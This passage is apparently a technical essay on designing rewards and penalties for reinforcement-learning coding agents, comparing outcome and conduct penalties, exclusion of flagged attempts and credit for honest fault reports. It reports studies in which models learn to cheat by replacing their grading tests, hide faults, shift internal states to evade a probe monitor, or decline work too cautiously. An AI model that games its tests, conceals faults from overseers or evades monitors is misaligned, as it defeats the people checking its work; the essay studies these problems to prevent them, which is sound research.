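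The next step is to narrow the penalty to the faulty action, as Li and Shi's action-level rules do. Cursor took a different approach with Composer 2.5. According to the DevOps.com article *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents*, the company inserts a short hint at the point where the agent went wrong, for example where it called a tool that doesn't exist. It then trains the model to act at that point as it would have with the hint. The rest of the session, which can run to hundreds of steps, keeps its ordinary reward. The article gives no measurements of how well this works.

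Sometimes a limit can replace the penalty. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) had a model solve several problems within one fixed token budget and compared this with length penalties. The penalties conflicted with the accuracy reward and training collapsed, while the fixed budget shortened the reasoning without a collapse. The paper concludes that limits are fundamentally better than penalties for controlling length. That seems too strong, because Cursor successfully trained Composer 2 with a length penalty, but a limit is worth trying when a penalty keeps conflicting with the main reward.

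If the model still declines too often, one option is to penalise inaction. Xu and colleagues deducted 0.1 when an agent gave no answer and another 0.1 when it never searched. The larger agent stopped withholding answers, and its average score across seven question sets rose from 39.1% to 42.9%, while a smaller agent's rose from 28.8% to 32.1%. However, the deduction for not searching would fail the competent-performer test, because an agent that already knows the answer doesn't need to search.

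In simple cases, penalising inaction is equivalent to reducing the penalty for errors. For example, rewards of 1 for success, −2 for failure and −1 for declining are equivalent to 1, −0.5 and 0 (add 1 to each, then halve), which are the user's values in the logging example. The two corrections differ when only some inaction is wrong. A penalty on inaction can apply only to needless questions, while a smaller penalty for errors makes the model bolder everywhere. When errors already carry no penalty, as in Xu and colleagues' runs, only the penalty on inaction is available.

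The next step is to reduce the size of the penalty, and one way is to cap the total. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a deduction that grows with the length of the reasoning up to a maximum, and that is weaker when the user asks for more effort. A cap keeps long answers from losing all their reward, but once the deduction reaches the cap, extra length is not penalised. With a deduction of 0.1 per thousand tokens and a cap of 0.3, an answer of 3,000 tokens and one of 30,000 both lose 0.3.

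Composer 2's length penalty keeps growing but does so ever more slowly:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here x is the effort the agent used, and k and q determine the penalty curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort add 2 to the penalty, and so do the 7 units between 8 and 15. The penalty therefore rises quickly during a short task, while an agent on a long task can continue without losing much more for each step.

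Group normalisation can cancel a reduction in the size of a penalty. Cursor avoids this by not dividing advantages by the standard deviation, so a small deduction for style stays small when every attempt in a group is equally correct.

The last step is to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour disappeared. It comes last because it discards useful learning and the behaviour will disappear again if the reward is still wrong. It is possible only if an early enough checkpoint was kept. *Luck Is Not Skill* saved the trainer's full state every 20 steps, but one group of its runs kept only the last two checkpoints.

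Changing the training settings may not rescue a model that has already collapsed. After rStar2-Agent reached its best accuracy at step 510, further training made both the policy and the reward collapse. The researchers tried sampling more randomly, allowing longer answers and more tool calls, loosening the clip, and starting with a fresh optimiser, but none of these helped. They suspect that the model had reached the limit of its ability rather than received too many penalties, and they kept the version from step 510.

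### Why removing the penalty may not bring a behaviour back

Removing a penalty changes the reward for an action, but the policy can learn this only by taking the action. Suppose that without the penalty, answering always earns 1 and declining earns 0. If the policy answers with probability P and the step size is 1, the average update to its log-odds of answering is P(1 − P), so P grows at a rate of P²(1 − P)². The table shows how many average updates it takes for P to reach 50%.

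| Chance of answering when the penalty ends | Updates needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13 |
| 1% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 |
| 0.002% | about 50,000 |

When answers are rare, the wait is roughly 1/P, so a behaviour that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to return. At 0.002%, which some of Che and colleagues' models reached, only about one group of eight attempts in 6,250 would contain an answer. The real figures depend on the step size and the algorithm, but the designer should check how often the policy still samples the behaviour before deciding whether to wait.

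If the behaviour has almost vanished and no earlier checkpoint exists, a temporary bonus for it may help. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that such a bonus can have a lasting effect. Agents trained only for correct answers made only about one image-tool call per question. Agents first rewarded for using the tools kept making three to five calls in a later stage without the bonus.

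A bonus for every tool call led to many redundant calls, while a bonus only for calls that bore directly on the answer made the agents explore too little. Combining the two produced a rate of tool calls in between. A designer who uses a bonus to restore a behaviour should remove the bonus once successful attempts appear regularly, then check on held-out tasks that both the behaviour and task success persist without it.

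## Comparing punitive oversight with its alternatives

A designer can prevent the harm a penalty does by repairing the penalty, penalising something other than the result, or responding to faults without penalties. Suppose a software agent edits a company's database and sometimes damages it. The designer could train the agent under any of five regimes.

1. An outcome penalty deducts reward whenever an edit causes damage, even if the agent took every reasonable precaution.
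2. A conduct penalty deducts reward only when the agent was careless, for example by skipping a backup.
3. A reward-only regime pays for finished jobs and deducts nothing for bad ones.
4. Exclusion removes the attempts that a checker flags, so that training learns nothing from them.
5. Credit for honest reports leaves the reward for the job alone and adds a separate reward when the agent accurately describes the faults in its own work.

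A fair comparison uses the same checker, mix of tasks, and budget for computing and human review for every oversight regime. Otherwise, a better checker or easier tasks may explain the result. The comparison should measure useful work as well as faults, because an agent that does nothing would score best on faults alone. It should also measure penalties on sound work and how often the agent discloses its own faults.

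The next example uses invented numbers. Half the jobs are easy and half are hard. A careful job earns the agent 3, and a careless one earns 4 because it is quicker. Careful work causes damage on 10% of easy jobs and 40% of hard ones, while careless work causes it on 50% and 80%. Each penalty is 10, and doing nothing earns 0. After allowing for damage, a careful job is worth 6 to the company, and a careless one is worth 2, or 4 if the agent discloses its faults so that staff can repair them. The checker always detects damage, but it misjudges whether the agent was careful either 5% or 35% of the time.

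| Regime | Value per job, 5% error | Value per job, 35% error |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct penalty | 6 | 0 |
| Credit for honest reports | 4 | 4 |
| Outcome penalty | 3 | 3 |
| Reward only | 2 | 2 |
| Exclusion of careless work | 2 | 2 |

The conduct penalty goes from the best option to the worst as the checker's error rate rises from 5% to 35%. At 5% error, careful work earns an average of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the agent does every job carefully. At 35%, it earns 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so the agent does better by doing nothing. The outcome penalty doesn't depend on judging conduct, but it makes the agent decline the hard jobs, where even careful work averages 3 − 4 = −1. Credit for honest reports leaves the agent careless, but an honest report still matches the checker's view 65% of the time at the higher error rate, so the agent still does better by reporting honestly.

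Exclusion eventually leads to the same careless work as reward only, but more slowly. Some careless attempts get past the checker and score higher than the careful attempts that remain. If half the attempts are careless and the checker's error rate is e, training drifts towards careless work at 2e(1 − e) times the speed it would without a checker. This is about a tenth of the speed at 5% error and a little under half at 35%. A short experiment can therefore overstate how well exclusion works.

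### Penalising flagged attempts or leaving them out

Excluding flagged attempts does less harm than penalising them when the checker is wrong, because exclusion only wastes a good attempt, while a penalty makes good work less likely. But exclusion also only discards bad attempts, when a penalty would make them less likely. Suppose a programming task gives a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that runs. Of four attempts, one is correct, two fail without cheating and one passes by cheating. The table gives their advantages under group normalisation.

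| Response to the cheat | Correct attempt | Each honest failure | Cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Exclude it | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Deduct 3 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

When cheating attempts are excluded from training, a cheat gets a better advantage than an honest failure. On tasks the model usually fails, training can therefore move probability from honest attempts to cheating without ever rewarding a cheat. Composer gained in a similar way from broken tool calls, which Cursor discarded.

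The rewards in this example come from Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flaw that let a program replace the tests that graded it. An earlier post by the same researchers, *Steering RL Training*, compared penalties with exclusion in the same kind of environment, using three runs of 200 steps per condition. Without intervention, the trained models cheated about 79% of the time. With perfect labels, penalties cut this to about 0% and exclusion to 0.9%, and both groups of models solved more problems than models trained without the flaw.

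With imperfect checkers, there was a trade-off between preventing cheating and preserving programming ability. Across all the checkers in the post, cheating rose above 20% in four exclusion runs but only one penalty run. Exclusion preserved slightly more programming ability, with scores 2.3% higher than under penalties at the same checker accuracy. The researchers suggest that mistaken penalties taught the models to avoid harmless features of good code, probably because GRPO penalises every token of a flagged attempt.

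Wong and colleagues later ran ten training runs of 400 steps for each condition, and exclusion appeared less effective. Even when they used perfect labels to remove every cheat, cheating emerged in four of the ten runs. The labels covered only programs that replaced the tests and failed the real ones. Programs that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the data, so training kept reinforcing test replacement. Designers who exclude bad outcomes should therefore check whether the behaviour that leads to them also appears in the remaining attempts.

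Exclusion did better than penalties when the checker was a probe, a small model that reads the trained model's internal states. Under penalties, those states shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score, but under exclusion they did not shift. Some models trained with exclusion still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the start. Exclusion had no advantage when the checker was a language model reading the code. Wong and colleagues recommend exclusion with probes, where the danger of teaching concealment is greatest.

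Their results in two other environments support a cautious version of this advice. In a medical chat task whose reward partly favoured agreeing with the patient, they combined exclusion with a more sensitive probe and easier questions. Unwanted agreement fell by 22.4 percentage points, and performance fell by 1.2 points. A stronger language-model judge, used with penalties, cut unwanted agreement by 23.2 points without reducing performance. In a biography-writing task, removing exclusion from the probe method slightly improved the results.

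These comparisons hold the starting model, the problems and the number of steps fixed, but excluding flagged attempts leaves less data to learn from. If a checker flags half of a batch of 256 attempts, only 128 affect the policy. In one run in *Steering RL Training*, exclusion removed more than half the attempts, and the few cheats that the checker missed had a large influence. A fairer test could randomly drop the same number of unflagged attempts from the penalty run.

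Using easier tasks can also reduce cheating without any penalty. On Wong and colleagues' hardest set of problems, where the model initially solved 20%, all ten unmonitored runs learned to cheat. On an easier set, where it initially solved 49%, six did. At the start, an honest attempt earned an average of about 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 on the hard set and about 1.97 on the easier one. Cheating still earned 3.5, so the easier set reduced the advantage of cheating without removing it. It also gave the model more honest successes to learn from.

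Two other studies also found that penalties need not reduce useful work. *hacktrace* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for 120 steps, with and without penalties based on a checker's score. Honest solutions that also passed hidden tests made up 16–17% of attempts with penalties and 3–6% without them. The penalties apparently shifted the model from cheating to solving problems. The choice of checker mattered more as training went on. A simple checker based on word frequencies had lost most of its usefulness by step 240, and cheating was back to 46% of passing attempts.

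*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested exclusion at an earlier stage, removing cheating examples from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning began. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Penalties applied during training also preserved performance on the real task. Exclusion seems most useful before a model learns the bad behaviour, because a policy in reinforcement learning keeps producing new bad examples after earlier ones are removed, which a fixed dataset does not. Exclusion also needs accurate labels only once, while penalties need them throughout training.

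### Paying for honest reports

A designer who rewards honest reports has to reward all accurate reports equally, including those that correctly state that nothing went wrong. If only admitted faults earn a reward, an agent can collect it by leaving a small fault in every job and admitting it. With equal rewards, the agent gains nothing from the extra fault.

Admissions also have to cost the agent less than hiding a fault. Suppose an admitted fault costs a, and a hidden one costs λ if the checker finds it, which happens with probability d. Admitting the fault is better when

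$$a < \lambda d$$

With λ = 10 and a 30% chance of detection, the penalty for an admission must be below 3. If the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must be below 0.5. A designer with a less reliable checker therefore has to be more lenient towards agents that admit what they did.

Leniency can make carelessness worthwhile, though. If carelessness gains the agent 1 per job, the penalty for an admitted fault has to exceed 1 to discourage it. At 30% detection, any penalty between 1 and 3 encourages both care and honesty. At 5% detection, no size of penalty does both, so the designer has to choose between discouraging faults and encouraging the agent to report them. Where detection is poor, the main benefit of honest reports is that people can repair the damage.

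Aviation has long used this kind of leniency. A pilot in the United States who reports an unintended violation to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The same incentive applies to a trained policy, which also responds to the expected penalty for an admission. Pilots may also report because they want flying to be safe or trust the people who read the reports. A policy has no such motive unless training gives it one, so training may need to reward accuracy as well as remove the penalty for admissions.

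The number of reports is a poor measure of success under either system. An agent that makes 100 faults and reports 20% of them files 20 reports, as does a more careful and more honest agent that makes 50 and reports 40%. A designer can measure disclosure directly by planting known faults in the agent's work and counting how many it reports.

### When people punish on unreliable information

Economists study punishment with public goods games. Each member of a group chooses whether to keep some money or put it into a fund that benefits everyone. The group does best if all contribute, but each member does better by keeping the money and sharing in what the others give. In many versions, members can pay to reduce one another's earnings.

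In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (2012), Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner varied the severity of punishment and the quality of information. When group members could see exactly who had contributed, more severe punishment raised average earnings, even after subtracting the cost of punishing. The researchers then introduced errors that gave each contributor a 10% chance of appearing not to have contributed. With these errors, ordinary punishment left groups worse off than no punishment, even in the long run. Severe punishment brought earnings back to roughly the level without punishment, because the extra cooperation offset the cost of punishing.

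This result is a good reason to test more than one penalty size when a checker makes mistakes, because a larger penalty may not do more harm than a moderate one. But the U-shaped pattern may not appear in training. Every punishment in the game destroys money, while a negative reward does harm only if it makes the policy worse. People may also resent an undeserved punishment and retaliate. We don't need to assume that a policy feels resentment, but it will still learn to avoid sound work that is often penalised.

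*Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015) reports a later experiment in which groups decided by majority vote whether to punish a member. Voting raised cooperation and earnings, whether members had accurate or error-prone information, mainly because it prevented them from punishing people who had cooperated.

A designer could penalise an attempt only if at least two of three checkers flag it. If each checker wrongly flags 10% of good work and their errors are independent, the majority wrongly flags only 2.8%. If each catches 80% of faults, the majority catches 89.6%. But real checkers share weaknesses. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, and three other judges lost between 30% and 34% on the same attempts, although the model had never trained against them. A vote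 among those four judges would have removed fewer errors than it would if their errors were independent.

Fischer et al. (2016), in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, found that giving one person the power to punish ended the punishment of cooperators but did not increase cooperation. A training run usually has a single scoring system already, so it avoids spiteful punishment, but central control does not correct the scoring system's mistakes.

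### Human judges and accidents

The conduct penalty relies on someone judging whether the agent was careless, and people find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge. Fiery Cushman, Anna Dreber and colleagues tested this with a game in which one player divided $10 by rolling one of three dice. One die usually produced a selfish division, another a fair one and the third a generous one. The second player knew which die the first had chosen and could then reward or punish the first player. Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2009) that he would tend to reward a player who chose the selfish die but happened to give the money away, and might punish one who chose the generous die but happened to keep it.

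TIME's *For punishment, actions speak louder than intentions* reports that players on average punished bad outcomes that followed good intentions and rewarded good outcomes that followed bad ones. Responsibility still mattered to some extent, since players in comparison groups were much more sensitive to a stingy outcome when they believed the other player had at least some control over the division.

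This matters for a policy because people often supply the labels it is trained on. Suppose raters call careful work careless 5% of the time when it ends well and 40% when it ends badly. If 10% of careful work ends badly, they mislabel 8.5% of careful work overall. But if they review only failures, which takes less work, they mislabel 40% of the careful work they see. Hiding the result from the raters should help. The game doesn't show whether punishing outcomes teaches people to behave better, which Cushman planned to study later.

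People can also respond to bad conduct by ending the relationship. Martin and Cushman (2015) distinguish punishment, which aims to change a partner's behaviour, from ostracism, which aims to avoid further dealings with them. Leaving protects a person even if the former partner learns nothing. Discarding a bad attempt doesn't protect a designer in this way, because the policy that produced it is still being trained.

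### Feedback that people mean as a message

People may use rewards and punishments to signal whether an action was right. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compared this explanation with another, that teachers expect the learner to maximise its total reward. Participants trained a virtual animal, giving feedback on single actions in one experiment and during continuous learning in another. Both experiments favoured the signalling explanation. The title of a later paper by Ho, Cushman and colleagues states the same conclusion: *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

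An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up its rewards, so it can learn something the teacher never intended. Suppose a teacher wants a robot to walk five steps along a path to a door, and gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. Walking straight to the door earns 5. Stepping forward and back earns 0.5 each time, so a robot that does it 20 times earns 10 without reaching the door. The teacher meant the −0.5 to mark a step back as wrong, but it is too small to cancel the +1 for stepping forward again.

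Here the penalty has to be at least as large as the reward it cancels. If a step back earns −1, pacing earns nothing and walking to the door is best. A designer who collects feedback from human teachers could also avoid treating their scores as rewards, for example by using the feedback only to learn which action the teacher considers right.

Human learners can also understand a reprimand that involves no loss. *Punishment*, a study of how people interpret sanctions, found that people expect punishments that only communicate disapproval to work as well as ones that impose a loss. In a standard policy-gradient update, however, a reprimand that leaves every reward unchanged has no effect. The designer has to turn the message into training data, as Cursor does with its hints for Composer 2.5.

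### Vague standards and excessive caution

A conduct penalty needs a standard of care, and the agent may not know exactly where the checker will set that standard. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) showed that this uncertainty can make companies facing the law either too careful or not careful enough. The published version of the argument is *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

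In their model, a company chooses a level of risky activity x, which causes harm L(x). It pays for all of that harm if x turns out to exceed the legal limit, and pays nothing otherwise. F(x) is the probability that the limit lies below x, so it is also the company's chance of having to pay. At the best level for society, x*, the company's incentive to increase x is

$$[1 - F(x^*)]\,L'(x^*) \;-\; F'(x^*)\,L(x^*)$$

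The first part encourages risk, because the company may escape paying for the extra harm. The second part encourages caution, because a small reduction in x lowers the chance of having to pay for all the harm. The company takes too much risk if the total is positive and too little if it is negative.

Suppose a coding agent makes x unchecked edits in a job. Their benefit is 20x − x²/2 and their harm is x²/2, so benefit minus harm is greatest at 10 edits. The checker's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range centred on 10. The last column gives the penalty, as a multiple of the harm, that would lead the agent to choose exactly 10 edits.

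| Range of the limit | Edits the agent chooses | Agent's expected reward | Correct multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 150 | 1 |
| 8 to 12 | 8.8 | 130 | 0.57 |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 125 | 1 |
| 0 to 20 | 11.0 | 126 | 1.33 |

The agent is too cautious when the limit is slightly vague and too bold when it is very vague. In each of the last three rows, an agent that makes 10 edits has a 50% chance of being penalised. A traditional rule in law and economics divides the harm by the chance of punishment, which would double the penalty here. With a limit between 8 and 12, the agent would then stop at 8 edits, even though the correct penalty is only slightly more than half the harm.

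The traditional rule does work if the agent is penalised only for the harm beyond the limit. With a range of 8 to 12, such an agent would choose 11.2 edits at the normal penalty and exactly 10 at double that penalty. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, likewise concludes that the rule generally sets the wrong penalty in two of the systems he compares. A designer who wants to raise a penalty because detection is poor should therefore first check whether the penalty jumps at the limit or rises gradually from it.

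Other legal scholars put less weight on over-caution. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that the change in behaviour matters less to a company than the increased risk of disapproval. The example supports this, because with a limit between 8 and 12, the net benefit of the agent's work falls only from 100 to 98.5, but its expected reward falls from 150 to 130. If the agent could earn 140 from an easier task, it would stop doing this one. *Probabilistic Compliance* argues that less uncertainty tends to produce more compliant conduct, which also favours clear rules.

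A policy makes thousands of attempts under the same checker, so it can learn where a fixed limit lies even if nobody states it. The model therefore applies best to a checker whose strictness varies from one attempt to the next, such as a language-model judge that gives inconsistent scores. Making that judge more consistent should reduce needless caution without changing the penalty.

### The case for strict penalties

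One argument for the outcome penalty is that proving carelessness can take a lot of time. Each of Wong and colleagues' programming runs produced 400 × 256 = 102,400 attempts. If a fifth of them had caused damage and a reviewer had needed five minutes to judge each one, the review would have taken about 1,700 hours. A program that only looks for damage could finish in a small fraction of that time. Automatic judges of conduct are also fast, and in *hacktrace* monitoring added less than a second to training steps of about 107 seconds. But an automatic judge can be wrong, and Wong and colleagues' judges became less accurate as the policy adapted to them.

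An outcome penalty also encourages an agent to find safer methods and avoid unusually risky jobs, even if the designer never thought of either. If the penalty always equals the harm the agent causes, it doesn't depend on a vague standard. In the coding example, the agent would maximise 20x − x²/2 − x²/2 and choose the ideal 10 edits. Calfee and Craswell's equations give the same answer when the agent is certain to be penalised for the harm it causes.

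A defender of outcome penalties could also object to their low score in the invented table. The agent declined hard jobs because careful work on them earned 3 and drew an average penalty of 4, although the company valued that work at 6. The reward for hard jobs was arguably too low. If the designer added 2 to the reward for every finished hard job, careful work would average 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 and careless work 4 + 2 − 8 = −2. The agent would then do every job carefully, and the company would get a value of 6 at both error rates. The outcome penalty would score the same as the conduct penalty when conduct is easy to judge, and higher than every other regime when it is not.

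This argument holds only if the checker finds the damage. If it notices only 10% of it, careful work on an easy job averages 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 and careless work 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the agent becomes careless. Discarding rare accidents or missing delayed ones has the same effect. Raising the penalty tenfold would compensate only if the checker missed damage at random. An agent that learns which kinds of damage go unnoticed can keep causing them without being penalised.

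Heavier penalties can sometimes make up for a checker that makes random mistakes. In the coding environment that Wong and colleagues used, a cheat earns 3.5 before any penalty, and an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns an average of 1.55. Suppose the checker is right with probability a, whether or not the attempt is a cheat. With a penalty of λ, honesty pays better when

$$1.55 - \lambda(1-a) > 3.5 - \lambda a$$

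The checker has to be right more than 82.5% of the time at λ = 3 but only about 66% of the time at λ = 6, so designers who can't improve the checker have a reason to raise the penalty. *Countdown-Code* offers some support for this, since larger penalties reduced cheating from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside its training tasks.

Wong and colleagues tested a penalty that rose with the probe's suspicion score, so almost every attempt lost some reward. When the maximum penalty was twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed into output that made no real attempt at the problem. By then, the average penalty was nearly as large as the reward for correctness, and such output often avoided the penalty.
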